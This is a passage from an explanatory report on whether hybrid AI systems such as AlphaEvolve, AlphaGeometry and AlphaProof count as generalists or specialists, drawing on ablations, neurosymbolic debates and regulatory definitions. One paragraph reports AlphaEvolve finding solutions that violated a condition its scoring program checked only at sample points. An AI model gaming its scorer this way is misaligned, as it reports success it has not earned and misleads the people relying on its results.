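AlphaEvolve's record for 26 circles was also a small improvement, and ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from the company Sakana AI, later beat it. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the earlier best as 2.634, AlphaEvolve's result as 2.63586 and ShinkaEvolve's as 2.63598. ShinkaEvolve's checker allowed overlaps of up to a ten-millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allowed none, but shrinking the circles to remove the overlaps would lower ShinkaEvolve's result by far less than its lead over AlphaEvolve. Sakana AI's paper *ShinkaEvolve* reports that the system needed only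 150 candidate programs.

Beating AlphaEvolve's result did not require a language model. FICO, a software company, reports that its Xpress solver, a commercial program for general optimisation problems, also did better, reaching 2.63592 once people had written the problem in its most natural mathematical form. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, adds that this happened within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement.

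### Uses in mathematics and engineering

The case for AlphaEvolve's generality rests on the range of its uses more than on any one record. Novikov and colleagues tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Preparing a later set of 67 problems took at most a few hours per problem on average.

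Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is idle, no further job can use the idle part. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that scores each suitable machine:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The scheduler picks the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job would take half of each resource on one machine, for a score of −3, and 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on another, for a score of −5.25. The job goes to the first machine because that leaves a more useful balance of free resources. Google tested the formula in a simulator, on recent workloads that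 AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then deployed it everywhere. The formula recovers 0.7% of Google's total computing resources on average.

The other three projects concerned the chips and code that run AI models:

- **Training Gemini.** AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. This made the kernel, the low-level program that does the multiplication, 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Engineers had previously needed months for this kind of work, and AlphaEvolve took days.
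- **Chip design.** It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. Google's later design tools found the same saving independently, so the practical gain was small.
- **Running models.** It sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in transformers, by 32%, and the steps before and after it by 15%. People confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

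By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had been applied to a still wider range of problems. Novikov and colleagues reported that it had improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, cutting one type of error by 30%. It had also helped a neural network for managing electricity grids find workable solutions in 88% of cases, up from 14%. Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) collected customers' results in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its models after AlphaEvolve had tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The logistics company FM Logistic shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%.

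Nearly all of these figures come from Google or its customers, who have reason to publicise successes and little reason to publicise failures. Peran and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check the results from Google's own systems. The figures are better evidence of how many fields AlphaEvolve can work in than of how often it succeeds in them.

### The argument that they are generalists

Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve needs no new training data or weights when it moves to another domain, such as from circle packing to chip design. Gemini's ordinary training already covers geometry, scheduling and the languages chip designers use, and the loop around the model stays the same. The user need only supply a scoring program, a starting program that can be very crude, and perhaps some advice.

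On the generalist view, this is a difference in kind. If a few hours of preparation can replace training a new system for each domain, success in one domain is a reason to expect success in others. A better general model should also improve the system in every domain. Fawzi and Romera Paredes predicted in *FunSearch* (2023) that their system would naturally improve as language models advanced.

The developers' decisions support this view. In a later update, Fawzi and Romera Paredes wrote that better general models had removed the need for models specialised in code, and that FunSearch could now run on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve beat results from AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system built for that problem and trained by reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues stress that it did so "despite being general-purpose". For data-centre scheduling, Google considered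 training a network by reinforcement learning but preferred AlphaEvolve's formula because it performed better and engineers could read and correct it.

In each of these cases, a loop around a general model replaced a trained specialist. The developers don't predict that this will happen everywhere, but by May 2026 Novikov and colleagues were calling AlphaEvolve a "versatile, general-purpose system". Sander's loop suggests that the scaffold can be very simple, at least for problems that take little compute to score.

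### What people still choose

The main objection is that people do much of the work before the loop starts. They choose a problem that is likely to suit the system, put it in a form the system can use, and decide what counts as success. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made its first discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. FunSearch's researchers noticed symmetries in some of its best programs for cap sets and rewrote the problem to exploit them, which led to larger sets.

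The formulation of a problem can matter a great deal even when the mathematics is the same. Ellenberg and colleagues used FunSearch to choose points from a square grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. On a 32 × 32 grid, the basic version found 46 points. When they required the set to be symmetrical, it found 52, close to the maximum of 56. They also tried the equivalent task of starting with a full grid and removing points. The programs FunSearch evolved for this task did worse, on average, than removing points at random.

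Advice in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set in a *q* × *q* grid contains, for every point of the grid, all the other points on some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it, without saying how, that a set could leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, which is many more when *q* is large. AlphaEvolve improved at once and eventually found such sets. In general, it did much better when its users were experts on the problem.

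The scoring program also has to be designed carefully, because the loop selects whatever raises the score. In some experiments, the program checked a condition only at sample points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that violated the condition between those points. Companies that use the system keep control of the scoring. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

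A defender of the generalist view can reply that human experts depend on the same kind of help. An engineering consultant also works on a problem the client has chosen, to a standard the client has set, and does better with a good briefing, but needing this help doesn't make the consultant a narrow specialist. AlphaEvolve can also use a hint in plain English or a research paper because its underlying model can interpret them, whereas nobody could have improved AlphaGo's play by explaining a strategy to it.

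This reply seems right about the underlying model but less convincing about the whole system. Using one loop for many unrelated problems is not enough to make a system a generalist in the sense that matters for forecasting. FICO's solver also serves many industries and needs only a new formulation for each, yet few people would take its success at packing circles as a sign of progress towards general AI. AlphaEvolve differs because of the knowledge its model brings. In Sander's experiment, for instance, Claude proposed the honeycomb pattern without any hint, though the prompt for the same problem in *SeaEvo* (2026), a similar system, explicitly mentions hexagonal patterns.

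In contract law, AlphaEvolve's method would remove one obstacle that AlphaProof's method faces, the lack of practice problems, because a general model has already read many contracts. The model could draft a thousand versions of a clause, but the method would not supply a program that recognises a good one, so the loop would have no reliable way to choose among them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* says that AlphaEvolve is "not a general-purpose solver" even within mathematics, since it is designed for problems whose solutions a program can score.

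## The view that they form a class of their own: AlphaGeometry and the neurosymbolic argument

AlphaGeometry is hard to group with either AlphaGo or Gemini. Its language model was trained only on geometry, so it lacks the broad training that AlphaEvolve draws on. The model only adds points to the diagram, and a deduction engine writes every other step of the proof. The engine is symbolic, meaning that it works with explicit statements such as "AB = AC". Systems that pair a symbolic engine with a neural network, such as this language model, are called neurosymbolic.

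On the third view, hybrids get their ability from the combination of their parts, so neither a game program nor a chatbot is the right comparison. AlphaGeometry is the usual example, and it is a good test of this view because researchers have since replaced its language model with much simpler methods.

### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

AlphaGeometry first runs its symbolic engine on the facts in the problem. The engine applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new, usually within seconds. It alternates these rules with algebra. For instance, it turns an equality between two angles into a linear equation in the directions of the lines. Solving many such equations together can reveal equalities that no single rule would give.

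The engine can't add anything to the diagram, though, and many proofs need an extra point or line. There are infinitely many to choose from, so the language model suggests one and the engine runs again. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails on its own, and the model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. The proof is then short:

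1. BD = DC, because D is the midpoint.
2. AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three pairs of sides are equal, so the triangles are congruent.
3. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles at B and C.

AlphaGeometry had to add three points to the diagram to solve one problem from the 2015 olympiad. It allows up to 16 rounds of suggestions and keeps the 512 most promising sequences of points as it searches.

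To train the model, Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams, and the engine deduced whatever it could from each. For every fact, a second program worked backwards to the smallest part of the diagram that the proof needed. Sometimes the proof used a point that the statement of the fact didn't mention. If a random diagram contained the triangle above and the midpoint D, for example, the engine would deduce that the angles at B and C are equal, and D would appear only in the proof. The model learned which points to add from about 9 million such proofs, out of 100 million in its training data.

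The resulting network has 151 million weights, a twentieth as many as AlphaProof's, and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. It can't read a problem in English, so people have to translate each one first.

### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

AlphaGeometry's formal language could express only 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi and colleagues raised this to 88% for AlphaGeometry 2, mainly by adding moving points and equations that combine several angles or lengths.

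They also rebuilt the engine, cutting the average time it took to finish its deductions on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. The new engine can also handle two points that have different names but turn out to be the same, which allows a common trick. To prove that two lines cross on a circle, AlphaGeometry 2 can add a point where one line meets the circle, prove that this point also lies on the other line, and conclude that it is the crossing point.

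The new language models use Gemini's architecture and learned from about 300 million machine-generated theorems. Several searches with different models and settings run at once and share the facts they prove. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving the translated version, adding one point to the diagram. Hubert and colleagues explain that the problem went to AlphaGeometry 2 rather than AlphaProof because Lean's library lacked some of the basic geometry.

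Chervonyi and colleagues turned all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry solves 27 of them and AlphaGeometry 2 solves 42, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9.

### What the language model adds

Trinh and colleagues measured the contribution of AlphaGeometry's parts on their original set of 30 problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
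|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine with rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and algebra | 14 |
| Full engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine with points chosen by human-written heuristics | 18 |
| Full engine with the trained model (AlphaGeometry) | 25 |

GPT-4, the strongest general model in this comparison, helped the engine solve only one more problem, while the small trained model helped it solve 11 more. Part of the small model's advantage came from learning how the engine works. When Trinh and colleagues trained it only on proofs with added points, leaving out the ordinary deductions that make up most of the data, AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems instead of 25.

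Broad training in mathematics didn't help AlphaGeometry 2 much either. Chervonyi and colleagues took a Gemini model already trained on mathematics and trained it further on their geometry data. It solved about as many problems as a model of the same size trained from scratch, though the two suggested somewhat different points and were useful together.

Search was essential. Of the 50 problems, 26 needed added points. Without a tree search, the models solved only two of these 26 with their single most likely answer, and nine with 32 varied answers.

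### Solvers without a language model

Later work with older methods makes it doubtful that the language model contributed as much as the increase from 14 solved problems to 25 suggests.

One such method, developed by the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün in the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran it in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) and found that it solved 15, nearly all within five seconds on a laptop. Combined with AlphaGeometry's engine, but without a language model, it solved 21.

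Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, went further with a solver called HAGeo. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points, chosen at random, and runs its engine. If that fails, it tries another selection, up to 4,096 times per problem. Duan and colleagues also tested a version that added random points without looking for coincidences.

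| Solver | Language model | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| Random points and HAGeo's engine | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

The average silver medallist would solve 22.9 of these problems and the average gold medallist 25.9. Duan and colleagues put AlphaGeometry's score at 24, because one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line.

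They also built a harder test of 409 problems. HAGeo solved 64% of them, random points 50%, and AlphaGeometry 43%, with roughly the same number of attempts each. This comparison is probably unfair to AlphaGeometry, which kept only 16 sequences of points instead of 512 so that it could run on the same machine. In the original experiments, a similar cut reduced its score from 25 to 21.

HAGeo's engine solves 15 of the original 30 problems with no added points, and adding random points raises that to 25. Most of the gain credited to AlphaGeometry's model may therefore come from adding points at all, if the engine is fast enough to test thousands of combinations. The evidence isn't conclusive, because HAGeo's engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and, like AlphaGeometry 2's, can handle two names for the same point. But it suggests that the human-written heuristics in the original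 ablation, which solved 18 problems, were a weak baseline.

The model may contribute more in AlphaGeometry 2, which HAGeo has not overtaken on the 30 problems. AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems in the larger set, but this doesn't show how much better the trained models' choices are than random ones. One of those models helped solve 27 problems after only 250 training steps, which again suggests that the engine and the search contribute a lot.

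Olympiad geometry is poor evidence about the progress of language models. HAGeo runs on an ordinary 64-core machine with no neural network, so someone might have reached the same level years earlier if they had tried. When that level was reached partly reflects when researchers took an interest in the problem.

### The neurosymbolic argument

These results weaken the case for the language model more than the case for combining methods. Even in HAGeo, one component proposes points that may or may not help, and another does the deduction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that AI needs both neural networks and symbolic programs, because networks learn better and symbolic programs reason more reliably.

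Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, cited that year's olympiad result as support for neurosymbolic AI. In his view, language models can't check their own output, so we must either abandon them or use them as parts of larger systems. He praised AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 for doing the latter, but called the human translation of the problems "a kind of cheat". That complaint is somewhat weaker now, since Gemini later translated 33 of 44 olympiad geometry problems into AlphaGeometry 2's language.

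Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees with Marcus about the long run. He argues that methods that use more computing for search and learning have repeatedly outperformed those that build in human knowledge. He told *Scientific American* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part "is probably a mistake" (*Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*).

Geometry offers little support for Sutton's view so far, because HAGeo's hand-written rules did better than AlphaGeometry's learned ones. The rest of the olympiad offers more. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts how systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025 while working in ordinary language from start to finish. A symbolic system can clearly help a language model, but Marcus's stronger claim, that a model can't reason reliably without one, now looks doubtful, at least for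 mathematics.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University study in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural model. The hybrid also succeeded in 78% of trials with four blocks, a version it had not seen before, while the neural models failed completely. But Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was "purpose-built", so its success is weak evidence about how hybrids would perform on tasks for which nobody has built a planner.

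### Language models as idea generators

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar argument about planning in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), but explain more exactly how to divide the work. They hold that language models can't produce reliable plans or check their own, but can suggest candidate plans and supply rough knowledge about a domain. In an LLM-Modulo system, outside programs called critics test each candidate, and the model tries again if a critic finds a fault.

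Suppose a company wants a delivery schedule for ten vans. The model drafts one, and a critic simulates it and reports that van 3 would be in two places at noon. The model revises the schedule until every critic accepts it. If the critics are sound, meaning that they never accept a faulty plan, the final schedule is valid however unreliable the model is. The model may never propose a schedule that passes, though, so a better model still makes the system faster and more likely to succeed.

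AlphaEvolve fits this description closely, but AlphaGeometry fits it less well because its engine constructs nearly the whole proof and the model supplies only a hint. A forecaster could therefore treat better results from AlphaEvolve as possible evidence of a better general model, while AlphaGeometry could improve a great deal through a faster engine alone.

Kambhampati's claim about what models can't do dates from February 2024, and it may not hold for newer models. The guarantee comes from the critics and doesn't depend on that claim. It would be just as useful with a model that planned well but sometimes made mistakes.

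### How wide the class becomes

The third view is most useful if hybrids differ clearly from general models, and that difference has been shrinking. Many general models now write and run short programs to calculate things. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, counts this as neurosymbolic because the computer follows the program's rules exactly. One of his examples is xAI's Grok 4. Scientific American reports that it scored 25.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 38.6% with them. But the tools included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts.

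Marcus later extended the label "neurosymbolic" to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to leaked source code containing a 3,167-line component full of fixed if-then rules. By that standard, nearly every deployed system is neurosymbolic, since the scaffold around any model is ordinary code. AlphaGo is too, and Marcus quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that it "was neurosymbolic as well".

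A class that includes AlphaGo, AlphaGeometry and most chatbots is too broad to replace comparisons of hybrids with AlphaGo or with chatbots. Marcus himself writes that neurosymbolic AI is "not one thing, but many". In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) leave open whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

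Kambhampati's account suggests a narrower definition, which would include only systems in which an outside program checks the final answer. Running Python is not enough, because the interpreter executes a calculation whether or not it is correct. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry would qualify, and so would AlphaEvolve when its scoring program is exact.

Under this definition, however, the same general model belongs to the class when Lean checks its proof but not when it drafts a contract. Much everyday programming falls in between, because automatic tests catch some errors and miss others. A forecaster who adopts the third view would therefore need to judge how completely a program can check the work, whichever system does it.

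## Criteria for calling a system a generalist or a specialist

The three views disagree about hybrids partly because each uses a different test: how much of the training was in one domain, whether the underlying model is general, or whether a program guarantees the answers. These tests can give different results for the same system, and several others are possible.

### Seven possible tests

- Does the system use the same weights as a general product? If it does, a better product should also mean a better system.
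- How much of the training compute went to the domain? A large share suggests that the developers paid for this skill in particular and did not get it as a by-product of broad training.
- Does the search procedure contain knowledge of the domain? If it does, developers have to rebuild it for other work. AlphaGeometry's engine is useless outside geometry, while AlphaZero's tree search suits many games.
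- Does the system need a verifier? This limits the tasks it can attempt.
- How much do people do for each problem? The more they do, the less of the result is due to the machine.
- Can the system switch to an unrelated domain without retraining? This is the most direct measure of breadth.
- Do the weights change for one problem? If they do, the network that solves the problem is not the one that handles everything else.

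Most of these criteria are matters of degree, and the answers depend on how broadly the domain is defined. Nearly all of AlphaProof's training was in "mathematics and code", but much less of it was in olympiad algebra. The amount of human work a system needs also depends on what counts as a new problem. AlphaZero needs no help with a new chess position, but it needs a new network for a new game. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats this need for human work as typical of narrow AI, which people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure after even a small change of context.

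### Narrow and general in "Levels of AGI"

One of the best-known definitions comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems by performance and generality. Performance has six levels, from "no AI" to "superhuman", and generality has two values, narrow and general. A narrow system handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classes AlphaGo and AlphaZero as narrow, and ChatGPT and Gemini as general.

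A general system's level depends on its performance across most tasks. To rate as "competent", it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so an expert score in mathematics alone would not raise its level. Morris and colleagues also rate language models as narrow systems for the few tasks they did well in 2023, such as writing short essays. The same model can therefore have both a narrow rating and a general one.

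Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. On that principle, the ability to switch domains matters most, and weights, compute and search are only clues to that ability. Human work still matters, because people can make a system look more general than its software is. For example, Morris and colleagues class Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where software can pass small tasks to human workers, as general but not as AI.

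They don't specify the number or proportion of tasks that makes a system general, though they expect it to be very high. No one could apply such a rule precisely yet. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Hybrids are hard to classify when the framework has only two categories. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raised this problem with the framework for agents in general, and that they prefer five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent masters. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", for complex tasks across several domains. AlphaEvolve fits this category better than either of the original two, since it has worked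 on geometry, chips and warehouse routes but can't do most office work.

### The Metaculus requirement of unity

Forecasting sites need definitions that will settle a question years later. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires one unified system that can handle all the tests, so developers can't simply join programs that each specialise in one. As a sign of unity, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it assembles a model.

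The silver-medal result of 2024 would not meet this requirement, because it came from separate programs and people passed each problem to the right one. AlphaProof Nexus is harder to judge. Its general model can explain what it is trying to prove, but it can also hand a step to AlphaProof, which can't explain anything in English. The requirement doesn't specify how much of a system's skill may come from a specialised tool.

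### The European Union's test for general-purpose models

The European Union's definition determines which companies have legal duties. Its AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives no exact cut-off, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the same threshold.

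The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose because its range of tasks is narrow. A model that can only play chess does not meet the conditions, however much compute was used to train it, because it can't generate language, and AlphaZero is excluded for the same reason.

AlphaProof is a closer case. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For the early training of AlphaProof's network, with 3 billion weights and about 50 passes over 300 billion tokens, that gives:

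$$6 \times (3\times10^{9}) \times (300\times10^{9}) \times 50 \approx 2.7\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This estimate is probably too high, because the network's encoder and decoder each process only part of the text, but even half of it would exceed the threshold. The Commission counts code as text, so Lean tactics should qualify as language. AlphaProof therefore seems to meet both conditions even before its reinforcement learning. Only the exception for narrow models would keep it out of the category.

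AlphaGeometry's training compute falls far short of 10²³ FLOP. Its network has 151 million weights, so it would have to train on about 110 trillion tokens to reach that level, or more than a million tokens for each of its 100 million training proofs.

Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For example, if a model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a legal software firm that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further on contracts would take on those duties. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes about ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large.

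If the original developer does the extra training, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the training uses. This makes sense for assigning legal duties, but which company did the training doesn't matter for forecasting.

### Testing abilities instead of compute

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, proposes testing abilities directly. The tests would cover four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The study compares several ways of combining the scores but doesn't set a pass mark.

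The choice matters most for specialists. Suppose one model scores 0.9 in reasoning and 0.1 in each of the other areas, while another scores 0.3 in all four:

| Way of combining the scores | Specialist | Even performer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The ordinary average can't tell the two apart. The other two penalise weak areas more heavily, so they are better measures of generality.

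Burden and colleagues also note that tools such as web search and calculators can greatly extend what a model can do, and that policymakers may need to decide which tools a model gets during the test. This decision could determine a hybrid's result. Gemini with AlphaEvolve's loop can find constructions that it would be unlikely to produce in a single answer, but the loop doesn't make it better at comforting a customer.

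In a companion study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) suggest deciding whether a modified model counts as new by comparing its abilities or individual answers before and after the change, or by using compute and data as substitutes that are easier to measure. They note that a modification could narrow the range of tasks a model does competently, which might affect whether it still counts as general-purpose. Under this approach, a copy of AlphaProof trained on variants of one problem might be a new model if its behaviour changed enough, even with the same maker.

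### The tests applied to seven kinds of system

In the table, "a general model in a Lean loop" means a system like the simple version of AlphaProof Nexus, in which an ordinary language model writes proofs and revises them when Lean rejects them. The 2025 olympiad models are the OpenAI and Google DeepMind models that reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language.

| System | Same weights as a general product | Training compute spent on the domain | Domain knowledge in the search | Needs a verifier | Human work per problem | Switches domain without retraining | Weights change for one problem |
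|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | All | Rules of the game | Yes | None | No | No |
| AlphaGeometry | No | All | Rules of geometry | Yes | Translation into its formal language | No | No |
| AlphaProof | No | Nearly all, counting mathematics and code as one domain | Little beyond Lean | Yes | Translation into Lean, which Gemini can often do | Only within mathematics | Yes, on hard problems |
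| FunSearch | Yes, a ready-made code model | None added | In the user's skeleton | Yes | Skeleton and scoring program | Yes, where a program can score answers | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes, Gemini | None added | Only what the user supplies | Yes | Scoring program, starting program, advice | Yes, where a program can score answers | No |
| General model in a Lean loop | Yes | None added | Little beyond Lean | Yes | Statement in Lean | The model can, the loop can't | No |
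| 2025 olympiad models | Unclear, but related to general models | Not published | Not published | No outside verifier reported | Little reported | Probably | None reported |

"None added" means the hybrid's developers did no extra training. The companies that built the underlying models may have trained them heavily on mathematics and code, and outsiders usually can't tell how heavily.

AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry are specialists on most of the tests. Results for the other systems are more mixed. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve look like generalists if the test is whether they use the same weights across tasks, but not if it is whether they can work without a verifier.

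When a general model works in a loop with Lean, we can classify either the model or the whole system. The system resembles AlphaProof, because both take a statement in Lean and return a proof. But its model can also write a letter, which AlphaProof's network can't do. When such a system solves nearly every Putnam problem in a collection, the result is evidence about a general model, even though the system is narrow.

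The search test gives odd results when used alone, since it makes AlphaZero look fairly general.

Changing a system's weights for one problem is also hard to classify. It can be seen as specialization because it produces a network for a single task. But Morris and colleagues say generality requires learning new skills, and AlphaProof learns when it trains on variants of a hard problem. The important difference may be that a person who learns a new technique for one problem usually keeps it and can still do everything else, while AlphaProof starts the next hard problem from its main network again.

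Several of the tests overlap, so counting how many a system passes would not resolve these disagreements. A network trained on only one domain usually has its own weights and can't switch to another domain, so these three results are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

### General methods and general models

OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result prompted an argument about what "general" should refer to. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Asher (2025) relayed the company's account that it had trained the model on a large variety of tasks and not mainly for the olympiad. Asher took this to mean the method was completely general.

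Another participant, Andy Jiang, objected that general training techniques can still produce a specialised model. AlphaGo Zero's training method would suit many games, but the network it produced only plays Go. Jiang accepted that OpenAI's model might be general-purpose but thought OpenAI might also have tuned it for the olympiad.

Jiang's point about methods seems right. A method is a way of producing models, each of which is a particular set of weights. Developers still have to adapt a general method to each new domain, which took months for the move from Go to chess but years for the move to Lean proofs. A general model, by contrast, can improve in several domains at once.

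The natural reply to Jiang is that training history doesn't matter if the finished model does well elsewhere. A model that can solve olympiad problems, repair code and review a contract is a generalist even if its developers gave it extra training in mathematics. Similarly, under the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a model that its developers tuned for one domain can still count as general-purpose.

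This reply settles whether the model is a generalist, but not whether its progress in mathematics predicts progress elsewhere. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's argument that enough training data can make a model skilled at a task without giving it any general ability to reason. A generalist could reach gold-medal level mainly because its developers trained it on millions of mathematical exercises, and its other abilities might have barely changed. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much the model improved at tasks its developers did not target, as well as how many tasks it can do.

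Jiang also suggested checking whether OpenAI could soon prove open conjectures, as it should if its techniques carried over easily to research mathematics. OpenAI has since published the proofs that Schmitt ranked above those of AlphaProof Nexus. This makes it more likely that the techniques work beyond competitions. But it doesn't show that the 2025 model could have produced those proofs, and it is little evidence of how well the techniques work outside mathematics.

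### Choosing a test for a purpose

To forecast how a system will do on a new task, a forecaster should first ask whether the same weights can do it without retraining. The next question is whether the system needs a verifier, because that determines whether the parts of the system other than the language model will help. AlphaEvolve's loop would be little help in contract law, so a forecaster should look at how well Gemini drafts contracts on its own and give little weight to AlphaEvolve's records. The share of training compute spent on one domain is a useful correction, since a skill that needed heavy training in one domain is less likely to have improved performance in others.

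Crediting a method requires separating the contributions of its parts. A laboratory deciding whether to build a tree search or wait for a better language model, for example, would benefit most from knowing what knowledge the search contains, how much people prepared for each problem, and whether the system trained on the problem itself. Such training can take a lot of computation, as AlphaProof's training on problem variants shows. Whether the weights also power a chatbot matters much less for this decision.

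Regulators need a test that companies can apply cheaply before releasing a model. Training compute works fairly well because developers can estimate it before training starts. Regulating the underlying model separately from the scaffold also makes sense. Under the AI Act, a company that builds its own general-purpose model into a product still has to follow the rules for that model, so Google couldn't avoid them by offering Gemini only inside AlphaEvolve. But generality doesn't measure danger. A powerful model that only simulates physical systems would fall outside the general-purpose category, and regulators would have to rely on other rules, such as those for high-risk uses.

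## How far the results depend on the underlying language model

If hybrids are generalists, most of their ability should come from the general model inside them, and a better model should help them more than a better search. Researchers can test this by changing only one part of a system at a time. They have often varied the search this way, but much less often the model. The comparisons also need equal budgets, because almost any method finds more if it gets more attempts.

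### Early tests with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The earliest evidence suggested that the choice of language model hardly mattered. FunSearch used small language models, and Novikov and colleagues report that it got no benefit from larger ones. It relied on generating millions of programs per problem, so a slow model that wrote better programs may have been no more useful than a fast one that wrote more.

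AlphaEvolve did depend on its model. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues published an ablation on matrix multiplication in which they removed one feature at a time:

- **Evolution.** The model always received the same starting program instead of earlier successes.
- **Context.** The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- **The larger model.** A single small model wrote all the programs.
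- **Evolved instructions.** The model no longer suggested improvements to its own prompt.
- **Whole-file changes.** The model could rewrite only the formula that measures a candidate's error.

Each removal made the results clearly worse at the same computing budget. Removing evolution or context also worsened results on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. But the team published the results as curves averaged over three runs, without exact numbers, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributed. They tested the small model on only one of the two problems, and the models were from the Gemini 2.0 family, which is now several generations old.

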